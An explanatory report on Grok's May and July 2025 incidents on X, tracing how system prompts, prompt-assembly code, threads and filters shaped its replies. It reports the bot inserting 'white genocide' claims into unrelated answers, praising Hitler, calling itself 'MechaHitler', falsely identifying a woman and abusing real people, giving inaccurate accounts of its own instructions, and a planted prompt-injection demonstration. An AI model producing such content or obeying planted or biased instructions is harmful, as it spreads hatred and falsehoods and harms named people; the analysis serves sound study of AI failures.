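# Grok's extremist and conspiratorial posts of May and July 2025: causes, release controls and what they show about the safety of AI assistants

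## How the Grok bot on X produces a reply, and who can change it

Grok is a chatbot that the American company xAI released in November 2023 and built into the social network X. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. In May 2025 Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes, and in July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler. xAI attributed both episodes to instructions that its own systems had given the model. Whether that explanation is correct depends on how Grok produces a reply and who can change the process.

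Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and ran it throughout 2025. In March 2025 xAI bought X, so one owner controlled the model, the bot's account and the platform it posted on. Gerut (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. xAI has since changed its name twice. Chu (2026) reported in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* that Musk agreed to the latest change, which replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence", in October 2026. The company is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI.

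Musk presented Grok as a "truth-seeking" alternative to other chatbots, which he considered left-leaning. Programmers under his direction worked to rid its replies of "woke ideology", according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. By June 2025 he was complaining in public that Grok was "parroting legacy media". On 21 June he asked X users to post things that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", for use in training. Users' replies included claims that exposure to second-hand smoke is not real and that Covid-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved the bot "significantly". These statements show which way Musk wanted to shift Grok's replies, but not which part of the system xAI changed to do it.

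### From a tagged post to a public reply

Since 7 March 2025, X users have been able to summon Grok by writing "@grok" in a post. The message the bot received most often in its first six months on X was "@grok is this true?", according to the news site Indicator. That question is a useful example to follow through the system because "this" refers to another post, and a program that received only the user's words could not answer it.

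Software therefore has to collect more material first. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, sampled 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025 and found that 79.8 per cent of requests were replies inside an existing thread. Posts from that thread become part of the context, everything the model reads before it answers. The context can also include search results. According to X's help page, Grok decides for each query whether to search public X posts and the web.

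The software also adds the system prompt, text that the company places before the user's message to tell the model how to behave. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, a news report of May 2025, quoted a line from the @grok bot's version: "You are extremely skeptical." On the code-sharing site GitHub, xAI lists separate prompts for its chat assistant and for the bot, written as templates with blanks and conditions that a program fills in when the prompt is used. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025) reproduced the chat assistant's template, in which a line about searching the web appears only if a separate setting leaves search switched on, and lines about remembering past conversations appear only if memory is on. The template shows only part of what the model will receive, since the rest depends on the code that fills it in.

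The model receives all of this as one continuous text and writes its answer piece by piece. Because of its training, it tends to treat the system prompt as instructions and the thread as material to discuss, but nothing strictly enforces that distinction, so it could follow an instruction in a stranger's post as if it came from xAI.

The @grok account then posts the reply publicly, often in fewer than 450 characters. The median wait in Bobek and colleagues' sample was 2.68 minutes. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 7.1 million requests in the last seven days of August 2025, and found that the bot answered about 62 per cent of requests over three months. At that rate, it would have posted roughly seven replies a second that week, far too many for staff to read before publication.

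Most of these replies reach very few people. Half of those that Mei and colleagues tracked had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours, and the median reply in the earlier sample had 44 impressions and no likes. A few reach many more. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean of 38.8 likes per reply across 182,707 threads, though its collection method may favour busy or controversial threads. A faulty instruction can therefore produce many bad posts that almost nobody notices until someone shares a screenshot.

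### The public bot and the private app

The @grok bot is an account on X that replies publicly when a user tags it. Migliarini and colleagues found that users often called on it to settle disputes about elections, wars and vaccines. Users can also chat with Grok privately through a button on each post, the Grok icon in X's menu, or xAI's separate app.

In July 2025 the newsletter writer thezvi observed in *No, Grok, No* that the output of Grok's public account on X differed a lot from that of the private tab, and that by all reports only the public account had gone wrong that week. xAI had made a similar distinction in May, when it attributed the fault to "the Grok response bot's prompt on X" in a statement reprinted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

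*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) provides a more systematic comparison, based on a sample of 100 posts. The bot's verdicts agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5 per cent of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0 per cent of the time. Versions of Grok accessed through xAI's interface for software developers agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot did, at a rate not significantly different from the fact-checkers' agreement with each other.

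If two products run on the same model and only one misbehaves, it is reasonable to suspect the text and code around the model. But outsiders cannot check that the bot and the app run on the same model, because xAI could use a different version for each. The July reports of a difference between them were also users' impressions, and nobody had put the same questions to both products under controlled conditions.

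### Six places to intervene

An assistant's operator is the company that runs it and controls its instructions, here xAI. An operator-level change is one made by someone inside the operator, with or without permission. Only people inside xAI can change five of the six layers below, but anyone on X can change the sixth, which consists of the thread and the posts that a search retrieves. The times are typical of such systems.

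| Layer | When a change takes effect | Who can make it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | After weeks or months | xAI's training staff | A new model, if xAI announces one |
| Fine-tuning | After hours to weeks | xAI's training staff | Altered behaviour, with no sign of its cause |
| System prompt | From the next reply | Any employee with permission to edit it | The wording, if xAI publishes it or the model repeats it |
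| Code that assembles the prompt | When the new code goes live | xAI's software engineers | Almost nothing, since the published template can stay the same |
| Thread and retrieved posts | As soon as someone posts | Any X user | The posts, unless the author deletes or disguises them |
| Output filters | When the filter goes live | xAI's software engineers | Missing or deleted replies |

Training and fine-tuning change the model itself, so they affect every product that uses it. According to X's help page, public X posts and users' conversations with Grok can both serve as training material. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, such as good answers to contentious questions. If xAI used the "politically incorrect" facts that Musk solicited, they would have entered at this stage. The pseudonymous commentator roon, whom thezvi quotes, suggested that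 a careful attempt to shift a model's politics could start with thousands of tasteful responses to touchy questions, and argued that trying to do it with a prompt would turn the model into "a clownish insecure bundle of internal contradictions".

Editing the system prompt is the easiest way to alter an assistant, and it leaves the model itself unchanged. People disagree about how much such an edit can do. Alex Mahadevan, who works on AI at the Poynter Institute for journalism, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond. thezvi doubted that the line observers first blamed in July had that effect, and was confident that adding it to the prompts of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have caused nothing similar. Both views can be right, because a prompt's effect depends on the tendencies that training has left in the model, and these differ between models.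 An edit also does not necessarily require anyone senior. After an incident in February 2025, Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, wrote that an employee had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation".

The code that assembles the prompt is the hardest layer to inspect from outside. It can add sentences to the finished prompt without changing the template on GitHub. xAI blamed this code for the July posts, and Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, noticed that one of the sentences xAI said was at fault appeared nowhere in the history of its published prompts.

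Users can also influence Grok's replies by planting instructions in posts on X. In February 2025 Willison described a demonstration by Fabian Stelzer, who had posted a disguised instruction beside the nonsense word "FriedGangliaPartyTrap". When anyone then used the word in a question, Grok's search found the post, and the model followed the instruction and produced a haiku praising a software product. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. An earlier investigation had shown that planted instructions could be written to target particular users, because Grok's system prompt at the time began with the user's name, handle and location. Instructions can also be hidden invisibly in a post, so a screenshot of a shocking reply may omit the words that produced it. xAI's search software selects which posts the model reads, so an operator can also shift the answers by changing that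 selection.

Most influence from the thread is simpler. Migliarini and colleagues ran the bot's replies from March to October 2025 through software that detects toxic language, which flagged 366 of them, or 0.09 per cent. They read the flagged replies and found two recurring situations, in which a user had either asked Grok to play a character or sworn at it and got the same tone back. The rate is a lower bound, because X may have removed the worst posts before the researchers could collect them. The software recorded no attacks on people's identity, even though the period includes July 2025. This is probably because posts had been deleted and the researchers sampled only about 150 conversations per six hours that month.

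An output filter blocks certain text after the model has written it but before it is posted. On 8 July 2025 the @grok account announced that xAI had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", and for a while the bot answered only with images. Such a filter changes what people see but not what the model tends to write. It is also hard to detect from outside, because more than a third of requests go unanswered anyway.

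### Why Grok's account of itself is weak evidence

When the bot behaves strangely, users ask it why, and its answers have appeared in news reports. A language model produces an explanation of itself the same way as any other reply, by continuing the text it is given. The bot cannot consult xAI's training records, code or edit logs.

The system prompt is a partial exception, because it is in the model's context and the model can copy it out. In February 2025 users got Grok to display an instruction about Musk and Donald Trump, and Babuschkin confirmed that an employee had added it. Without his confirmation, nobody could have ruled out that the model had made the instruction up.

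Grok's explanations of what caused its posts are less reliable. During the July episode it told one user that "No code was changed for bias", while another user reported that it credited Musk with a tweak allowing it to "call out patterns in Ashkenazi surnames"; thezvi collected both. The account later attributed the posts to "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration", but xAI's eventual explanation concerned instructions. The model may not even write everything posted under its name. The account posts generated text with rare exceptions, according to thezvi, and readers cannot tell which statements are the exceptions.

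Search makes matters worse because a model that looks itself up finds what other people have written about it. xAI found that its next model, Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched the web and came back with a viral meme about "MechaHitler". The company added a line to the prompt telling the model to distrust outside sources about its identity.

Grok's answers about its own instructions can mislead, even when they seem straightforward. In July 2025 a user asked Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, for its system prompt, and it replied that it was unable to show it. When asked whether the prompt contained explicit instructions to keep it secret, it answered yes. Willison at first took this for a deliberate policy, then added that the chat window might have failed to display text containing formatting tags. In a second correction, he added that the fragments that sometimes leaked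 out might have come from the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which the model had found by searching the web.

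## February and May 2025: instructions about Musk, Trump and "white genocide"

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February 2025, and within days users were sharing answers that embarrassed its owner. Asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty, the model put Donald Trump first. Asked who spread the most misinformation on X, it named Musk. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that xAI dealt with the first problem by adding a line to the prompt that kept Grok from commenting on death penalty cases. On 23 February users discovered another line, aimed at the second: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation."

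Users found the instruction in several ways. A pseudonymous X user called Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of the prompt and, in a post that the Latin Times reproduced, said the line was in the part about search results. According to eWeek, one user asked the bot to "print out all instructions" it followed when looking up the biggest spreader of disinformation on X. Others switched on the "Think" setting, which displays the text a model writes while working towards an answer, and MacRumors (2025) reported that this text mentioned the restriction. The line made Grok disregard the evidence against Musk whenever it searched, but it did not forbid criticism of him, and Walls could still get a foul-mouthed reply about what Musk and Trump posted.

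Babuschkin, who had co-founded xAI and ran its engineering, confirmed that the line was real and wrote that an employee had added it without asking anyone, thinking it would help. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he said this person had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He wrote that xAI removed the line once users pointed it out and that "Elon was not involved at any point". The Decoder also reports that xAI's review missed the line before a larger update went live. This does not fit easily with his account of an employee who consulted nobody, which suggests that no review took place. Babuschkin said the discovery reflected well on xAI because the company left its prompts open to inspection. The prompt included an instruction that Grok should never display it, which he said was meant to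 keep it from appearing in answers by accident.

Removing the line restored the old answers only temporarily. In April, The Decoder asked Grok 2 and Grok 3 who spread the most misinformation, and both replied that the biggest spreader was hard to identify, however the question was worded. xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or an adjustment to the output, though a change in what the search software fetched for both models would produce the same result. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Babuschkin answered "Good point" when someone asked for openness about these other ways of controlling Grok's answers.

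### The replies of 14 May

On 12 May, in the week that the @grok bot went wrong, the United States received a first group of Afrikaners as refugees from what Trump called a genocide. Afrikaners are members of the white minority that dominated South African politics under apartheid. On 13 May Musk shared a video of white crosses lining a South African road, with the comment "So many crosses". The original poster had written that each cross stood for a murdered white farmer. When users asked Grok whether this was true, it replied that the crosses belonged to the Witkruis Monument and commemorated farmers of any race, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*.

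xAI dates the change to the bot's prompt to about 3:15 AM Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May. Later that day Aric Toler, a reporter at the *New York Times*, noticed that the bot's replies kept turning to South Africa. One user had asked how many times the television service HBO had changed its name. The bot answered that it had done so twice since 2020, then began a new paragraph on "white genocide". Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*, reproduce it: "some claim it's real, citing farm attacks and 'Kill the Boer' as evidence". "Kill the Boer" is an anti-apartheid song whose title refers to white farmers. The paragraph went on to say that courts and experts put the attacks down to ordinary crime, and that the bot was "skeptical of both narratives".

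A baseball podcast asked Grok about the statistics of Gunnar Henderson, who plays for the Baltimore Orioles. Grok supplied a figure and then continued "Regarding the South African context", though no one had asked about South Africa. 404 Media printed the reply, which ended by reporting "no conclusive evidence of genocide per mainstream analyses".

Other replies leaned the opposite way. A user wrote "@grok where is this?" under a photograph of a grassy landscape. The bot said that it could not identify the place, then wrote that "distrust in mainstream denials of targeted violence is warranted". Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025) quotes this reply at length, including a sentence that names Musk as a voice highlighting the problem. According to Fast Company (2025), the bot responded to a question about the pitcher Max Scherzer with only a paragraph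 on South Africa. When users complained, the bot sometimes apologised and then returned to the subject.

The fault lasted several hours. 404 Media says it went on "all afternoon", so if xAI's time for the change is right, the altered prompt was live for most of a working day. Axios mentions screenshots from "the past few days", which would mean the fault began earlier, but it could not verify them. The off-topic replies had stopped by Thursday.

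Many of the replies had also disappeared. Axios found on the Wednesday evening that the landscape and baseball-salary replies were no longer visible, and Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that many others had been deleted. Neither xAI nor X published a count. The surviving evidence is mostly screenshots, which people choose for their strangeness and can fake. However, Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the television network CNBC got the same behaviour from the bot in its own test.

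### What is known about the claim itself

The "white genocide" theory alleges a plot to wipe out white people. The South African version is mainly about white farmers. In February 2025 a South African court called the idea "clearly imagined" and "not real", as reported in the BBC's *Claims of white genocide 'not real', South African court rules*. The Western Cape High Court (2025) was ruling on the will of Grantland Bray, who had wanted to leave $2.1 million to Boerelegioen, which the BBC describes as a white supremacist group. The court held the bequest invalid. Its remark about genocide came from this inheritance case, not from an inquiry into farm murders.

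Crime figures are more direct evidence on the claim of "white genocide". Nolan and Smith cite South African police data suggesting that farm attacks affect every racial group and that the great majority are robberies rather than racial or political violence. They also cite a 2018 analysis by the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American organisation that tracks extremist groups, which found that white South Africans were underrepresented among murder victims. Farm attacks do happen and can be brutal, but the evidence is against the claim that they are part of a campaign to exterminate a race.

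Grok had been giving much the same answer. Briefly's *Elon Musk’s AI, Grok, Dispels Claims of White Genocide* records an exchange on 30 March in which a user asked Grok to name South Africa's biggest right-wing liars. Grok named AfriForum, an Afrikaner lobby group. When another user asked why it was contradicting Musk, it replied that it had "called out AfriForum's 'white genocide' claims as lies". Its correction about the crosses came the day before the prompt changed.

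### Why the subject came up in answers about baseball

The system prompt is part of every context, so the model receives a line about South Africa even when a user asks about a baseball player. Many instructions apply only in certain circumstances. The February line mattered only when a search turned up sources about Musk or Trump, so nobody asking about baseball would have noticed it. A line with no condition, or with one that the model interprets loosely, can affect every answer.

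Two of the replies look very much like the product of such a line. Under the landscape photograph, the bot wrote that the question was "likely not tied to South Africa's farm attack debate", but then discussed that debate as the "broader topic implied". Nothing in the picture of grass implied it, so the suggestion must have come from elsewhere. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show and asked "is this true?" The reply, which she described to the Associated Press in a report carried by Newsday (2025), began "The claim of white genocide is highly controversial". The photograph contained no claim, so if the prompt contained one about South Africa, "this" could only refer to that.

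Before xAI had said anything about the cause, Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that the company was probably adding text about South Africa before whatever users sent. He argued that a subtler change to the model itself would have taken much longer and affected only relevant questions.

Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the prompt, but he described two other ways to produce the same behavior. Fine-tuning can overfit a model, so that it applies a newly learned pattern far too widely. Engineers can also strengthen a single concept inside a model, as Anthropic did in 2024 with "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its chatbot that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in answer to almost anything.

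The timing is better evidence of a change to Grok's instructions than the off-topic replies, which alone cannot rule out Riedl's alternatives. Grok was contradicting the genocide claim on 13 May and raising it in unrelated replies on 14 May. On 15 May, when Nolan and Smith asked about the claim, Grok called it "widely debunked". xAI could have switched to a differently trained model and back within a day, but editing a few lines of instructions is far easier, and xAI says that is what happened.

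### What the inserted text may have said

xAI has never published the words. Its statement, posted late on Thursday 15 May, said only that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

Grok gave a fuller version of the instruction when the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci asked it for an explanation, and presented the text as verbatim. According to Platformer, it told her that someone had instructed it to take the genocide narrative seriously. The Decoder adds that the instructions reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives" in general and to question established data. Nolan and Smith received a similar answer when they asked, that xAI had "explicitly directed" Grok to accept the narrative as real and to treat "Kill the Boer" as racially motivated. But when CNBC asked whether xAI had programmed it to promote the claim, Grok answered no.

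If the altered prompt was still in place when Tufekci asked, Grok could have copied it. It could also have made up a plausible instruction from her question and from posts by people who had been guessing at one all day. The agreement between the versions that she, Nolan and Smith received is weak evidence that the text is real, because Grok can search X and find its own earlier explanations. Babuschkin confirmed the February line, but nobody at xAI has confirmed Tufekci's text, and Platformer warned its readers not to trust it.

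The replies themselves are a third source. Most of the surviving ones raise "white genocide" and then question it, often citing the courts that had rejected it. A bot that followed an order to accept the claim as real would have asserted it, so this simplest explanation of the episode is doubtful.

One explanation is that the instruction did tell Grok to accept the claim, and Grok only partly complied. Riedl noted that models can react unpredictably to hidden instructions that conflict with their other instructions. The line in Grok's published prompt about being "extremely skeptical" could have created such a conflict, as could whatever had led Grok to reject the claim in March. Another explanation is that the instruction only told Grok to treat the claim as unsettled, and Grok followed it closely. Either explanation fits the reply that calls the truth "complex", and also the landscape reply,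 which came closest to endorsing the claim. Even the milder instruction would have misled readers by presenting the claim as an open dispute when a court and the crime figures contradict it.

Golbeck noticed that the answers kept making nearly identical points, although chatbots' answers normally vary. She concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response and then made a mistake that caused it to appear too often. The replies do repeat the farm attacks, the song and the courts' view, but the wording changes, so it is more likely that the model was given points to cover than that software pasted in a stored paragraph.

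### The reply about the Holocaust

On Thursday 15 May, after the South African replies had died down, a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. Grok gave the figure supported by historical records, about six million, but added that it was "sceptical of these figures" because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". The Independent (2025), following *Rolling Stone*, reported that the same reply called the scale of the tragedy "undeniable" and condemned the genocide. The newspaper also noted that the US State Department's definition of Holocaust denial includes gross minimisation of the number of victims.

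When users asked the bot to explain this, it gave conflicting answers. Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s AI Bot Grok Claims ‘Unauthorized Change’ Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025) quotes one in which it attributed its scepticism to the change of 14 May, which it said had made it "question mainstream narratives". In another, collected by Futurism, it described the reply as "nuanced, not skeptical".

xAI did not say whether the two matters were connected. Its statement covers a response on one political topic and does not mention the Holocaust. The difference is easily lost. A letter that a task force of American lawmakers sent to the company in July, the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), says that xAI blamed the Holocaust comment on an "unauthorized modification". The explanation that linked the two came from the bot.

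The link is still possible. The Decoder suggested that a general instruction to distrust mainstream narratives, like the one in Tufekci's text, could have affected Grok's answers about the Holocaust as well as South Africa. But this explanation relies on a text that nobody has authenticated, and it assumes the altered prompt was still in use a day later, when the off-topic replies had already ended.

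A simpler possible explanation, which needs neither assumption, is the prompt that xAI put on GitHub that same Thursday. In it, xAI told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and added: "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." A model that applied those instructions to a death toll might write something close to what Grok wrote. If they were the cause, the fault lay in xAI's ordinary, approved instructions, and reversing the unauthorized change would not have fixed it. By 21 May, when The Decoder checked, Grok was answering questions about the Holocaust from mainstream academic sources, but a change to any of several parts of the system could have produced that improvement. Neither explanation has been established.

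### Who changed the prompt

xAI has acknowledged that someone changed the bot's prompt and got round the company's existing review in doing so. The admission was embarrassing, and it fits what outside researchers had inferred from the replies, so there is little reason to doubt it. The company did not say who made the change, what they wanted to achieve or how they avoided the review. Nor did it say what happened to the people involved, as Engadget noted.

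The phrase "rogue employee" comes from a joking reply by Grok that VentureBeat printed, not from xAI. The company wrote that "an unauthorized modification was made" and did not say who made it. It came closest to identifying anyone when it promised that employees would not be able to change the prompt without review in future.

Many observers suspected that Musk, who owned the company, was behind the prompt change. He had for years accused South African politicians of encouraging the killing of white people. SAN's *Musk's Grok giving unsolicited comments about 'white genocide' in South Africa* reports that he had also complained that the "legacy media" never mentioned white genocide. Grok had undercut the post he shared on 13 May, and the prompt changed the following night. Gizmodo also recalled a precedent from Platformer's reporting. In 2023, when a post by President Joe Biden about the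 Super Bowl drew 29 million views and Musk's drew 9 million, Musk flew to the headquarters of Twitter, as X was then called, and demanded changes to its algorithm. Users' feeds then filled with his posts.

This evidence shows that Musk had a motive and the power to act on it, but not that he changed the prompt or told anyone else to. Gizmodo thought he was the likely culprit but said that it had no proof, and that staff might have seen Grok correct their boss and decided to help him. According to Babuschkin, the employee in February had done something similar. VentureBeat considered whether a disgruntled employee had been making a statement or an experiment had gone wrong. The subject would also have suited a saboteur who wanted to embarrass Musk.

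The time of the change does not show whether Musk was involved. It was made at 3:15 AM in California, which prompted jokes about how late he stays up, but he was travelling in the Middle East with Trump. It was early afternoon in Qatar, where his plane landed at around that time. Babuschkin's assurance that Musk was not involved concerned only the February incident. xAI called the May change "unauthorized", which would be a strange description of an order from the owner, but it gave outsiders no way to check this. When a *Rolling Stone* writer asked Grok whether Musk was the rogue employee, it replied that it highly doubted it, but that answer is no more reliable than its other accounts of itself.

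### xAI's three promises

The statement of 15 May ended with three measures:

1. **Public prompts.** xAI would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, "starting now", so that the public could review and comment on every change.
2. **Extra review.** It would add "additional checks and measures" so that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
3. **Monitoring.** It was setting up a team, on duty around the clock, to respond to incidents with Grok's answers that automated systems had missed.

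The first took effect that day, when the prompts appeared on GitHub. For the other two the statement gave no date.

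## July 2025: the antisemitic posts and xAI's explanation of them

Less than eight weeks after xAI made these promises, the @grok bot praised Hitler. The problems began around 4 July 2025, when Musk announced an improved Grok without saying what xAI had changed. They continued until 15 July, when xAI corrected the behaviour of a new model, Grok 4.

Most of the times below come from a technical statement that xAI (2025) posted through the @grok account on the night of 11 July. The first antisemitic reply, which the news site ForkLog linked to, has a number in its web address that encodes the time of posting, 9:42 PM Pacific time on Saturday 5 July. It was already Sunday on the east coast, which is why *Inside Elon Musk's Grok* (Berkowitz, 2025) dates the start of the exchange to Saturday, while Wired's *Grok Is Spewing Antisemitic Garbage on X* (2025) dates it to Sunday.

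| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| Fri 4 July | Musk announces that xAI has improved Grok "significantly" |
| Sat 5 July, 9:42 PM | The bot names "Jewish executives" when a user asks who runs Hollywood |
| Sun 6 July | xAI's published prompt gains a line permitting "politically incorrect" claims |
| Mon 7 July, about 11 PM | A code update adds old instructions to the bot's prompt |
| Tue 8 July, morning | xAI staff notice the bot's replies and start to investigate |
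| Tue 8 July, about 3 PM | The bot calls its praise of Hitler an "unacceptable error" |
| Tue 8 July, 3:13 PM | xAI disables the bot |
| Tue 8 July, about 4 PM | The @grok account says xAI is removing posts and blocking hate speech |
| Tue 8 July, hour unknown | xAI deletes the "politically incorrect" line from the bot's prompt |
| Wed 9 July | Musk says Grok was "too compliant"; xAI launches Grok 4 that evening |
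| Fri 11 July, late | xAI apologises and publishes its explanation |
| Sat 12 July | Musk blames "garbage" in the underlying model |
| Tue 15 July | xAI announces fixes to Grok 4 |

### The replies of 5 to 7 July

The Hollywood exchange started with a post claiming that enjoying films becomes almost impossible "once you know". A user asked the bot, "once I know what?" The post was too vague to suggest an answer (MobileSyrup, 2025), but the bot gave one that included "anti-white stereotypes" and "forced diversity". Another user asked whether a particular group ran Hollywood and put these themes into films. The bot said yes and named Jewish executives at Warner Bros., Paramount and Disney. In a later reply, it passed on a theory that Jewish studio heads had set out to subvert the culture.

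thezvi thought that a very determined reader could still take these replies as reports of what critics say. Even so, they were a reversal. In June, according to eWeek, the bot had written that claims of "Jewish control" of the media were antisemitic.

Its answers on party politics had shifted too. When a user asked whether electing more Democrats would be a bad thing, it replied that this would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. It described electing more Republicans as not inherently bad. But its answers did not consistently favor the right. When asked about the floods that killed children at a Texas summer camp that weekend, it blamed Trump's cuts to the weather service, and Berkowitz noticed that it cited the Heritage Foundation for this as well.

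That weekend, Grok also answered a user's question about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as though it were Musk. When people challenged it, it repeatedly replied that someone had manipulated the screenshot, MobileSyrup reports, before it called the answer a "phrasing error".

### The posts of 8 July

On the Tuesday, a user asked the bot to identify a woman in military fatigues in a TikTok screenshot. A troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg had recently called the children who died in the Texas floods "future fascists". The bot said the woman was Steinberg and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children. It then said of her surname, "every damn time", a phrase neo-Nazis use to blame Jews for whatever they are complaining about.

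The identification was false. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced what appears to be the same video to a 2021 TikTok post, four years before the floods. Users pointed out the mistake, and Grok replied several times that it had been wrong. According to CBS News, it then kept making antisemitic remarks about Steinberg, sometimes later in the same conversation.

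Far-right users soon noticed. Andrew Torba, who founded the social network Gab, posted approvingly about it, and someone in the comments asked which twentieth-century figure would be best suited to "deal with this problem". Grok named Hitler. When a user asked why he would be effective, Grok described camps and the elimination of a threat that it linked to certain surnames. Czopek quotes this reply from the *New York Times*.

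The bot also began calling itself "MechaHitler", the name of a robot version of Hitler in the 1992 video game *Wolfenstein 3D*. thezvi's discussion suggests that a user had made it choose between this name and an antisemitic alternative, so "proclaiming itself MechaHitler" slightly overstates what happened. But thezvi also pointed out that the bot could have picked the other name and did not have to praise the one it chose. It kept using the name afterwards. Fox 7 Austin's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok makes antisemitic posts on X* quotes a later reply in which the bot called the original post "a sarcastic jab".

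Other posts abused real people. The bot wrote a detailed rape fantasy about Will Stancil, a liberal political commentator, according to The Forward's *Calling itself 'MechaHitler,' Elon Musk's AI tool spreads antisemitic conspiracies*. In Polish, it called Prime Minister Donald Tusk a traitor who had sold the country to Germany and the EU, with a string of obscenities, and insulted his wife. The news site Notes from Poland reported that one such post had more than 880,000 views before it disappeared, and another had more than 15,000. The bot also abused Mateusz Morawiecki, a former prime minister from the rival party. Turkish authorities said it had insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the country's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and religious values, and a court blocked some of its posts, Malay Mail (2025) reported.

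By Tuesday afternoon the bot had stopped writing text and was answering only with images, and then it stopped answering at all. xAI says it disabled the bot at 3:13 PM, so a member of staff probably wrote the announcement that appeared on the account at about 4 PM.

### Which posts users provoked

Users deliberately provoked many of the worst replies. NPR reports that neo-Nazi accounts goaded the bot into recommending a second Holocaust and that other users prompted the rape narratives. One of the most obscene posts about Tusk and his wife answered a request to describe a crisis in their marriage in the style of a gangster film. Krupa (2025) observed in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot drops the F-bomb on Donald Tusk* that the bot often picked up the language of the Polish users who were taunting it.

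The answer about Hitler is harder to classify. The question was loaded, because it treated Jews as a problem for someone to deal with, but Grok could have rejected the premise or named almost anyone else. The Forward asked Grok the same question the next morning, and it named Nelson Mandela, followed by Martin Luther King Jr. and Rabbi Abraham Joshua Heschel.

In a smaller group of posts, the bot made antisemitic remarks that users hadn't asked for. When a user asked who the woman in fatigues was, the bot added the comment on her surname. According to Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update*, it also brought up Steinberg when nobody had asked about her. Engadget lists as another unprompted case the bot's use of the number 88, neo-Nazi code for "Heil Hitler". That case is less clear-cut, since the bot had already written "Heil Hitler" in the thread and a user there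 had asked it for a joke about the Holocaust.

As in May, nearly all of this evidence comes from screenshots. But the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, ran its own brief test and concluded that Grok was reproducing terms that antisemites and extremists often use. It did not report how often Grok did this.

### xAI's explanation

xAI attributed the posts to an update to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot", meaning software that runs before the model receives anything to read. The update went live at about 11 PM on 7 July. It set off what xAI called deprecated code, which is code that programmers have retired but not deleted, and this added a block of old instructions to the bot's prompt. The block stayed there for 16 hours.

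It contained eleven instructions. Several were harmless, such as to answer in the language of the post and to make no promises to users. Others encouraged a certain attitude, including one that described Grok as "maximally based", internet slang for holding unpopular opinions without embarrassment.

After disabling the bot, xAI looked for the lines responsible through what it called ablations and experiments. In an ablation, engineers remove one part of a system at a time and see whether the fault goes away. xAI blamed three of the eleven lines:

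- one telling Grok to speak bluntly and not to worry about offending "politically correct" people;
- one telling it to work out a post's tone, context and language and to match them in its reply;
- one telling it to reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and leave out information already in the post.

According to xAI, these lines led the bot to put engaging the user ahead of its "core values" and to reinforce any leanings already in a thread, including hate speech. The company deleted the block, rewrote the surrounding system and tested the repaired bot on simulations of the threads where it had gone wrong.

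xAI never called this change unauthorized. It used that word in May, about an edit that had got round its review process. Some later academic papers apply the word to July as well, which is a mistake. By xAI's account, the July change was an update with an effect that nobody had intended.

The thread below Torba's post illustrates the explanation most clearly. The model received its instructions, the antisemitic comments and the question about who could "deal with this problem". An assistant would normally dispute the question's premise, but the instruction to reflect the post's tone pushes it towards accepting that premise. The instruction not to repeat the post means that the reply has to add something new, which in a thread full of hatred is likely to be more extreme. The line about offending people then weakens one reason for holding back.

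The reply became part of the thread, so when the next user asked why Hitler would be effective, the model's input included Grok's earlier recommendation of him. Language models tend to continue in the style of their input, so each reply made a worse one more likely. thezvi described the same process in a post before xAI had given any explanation. The process would also explain why the bot kept admitting its mistake about Steinberg and then repeating it, because the earlier replies were still there to copy.

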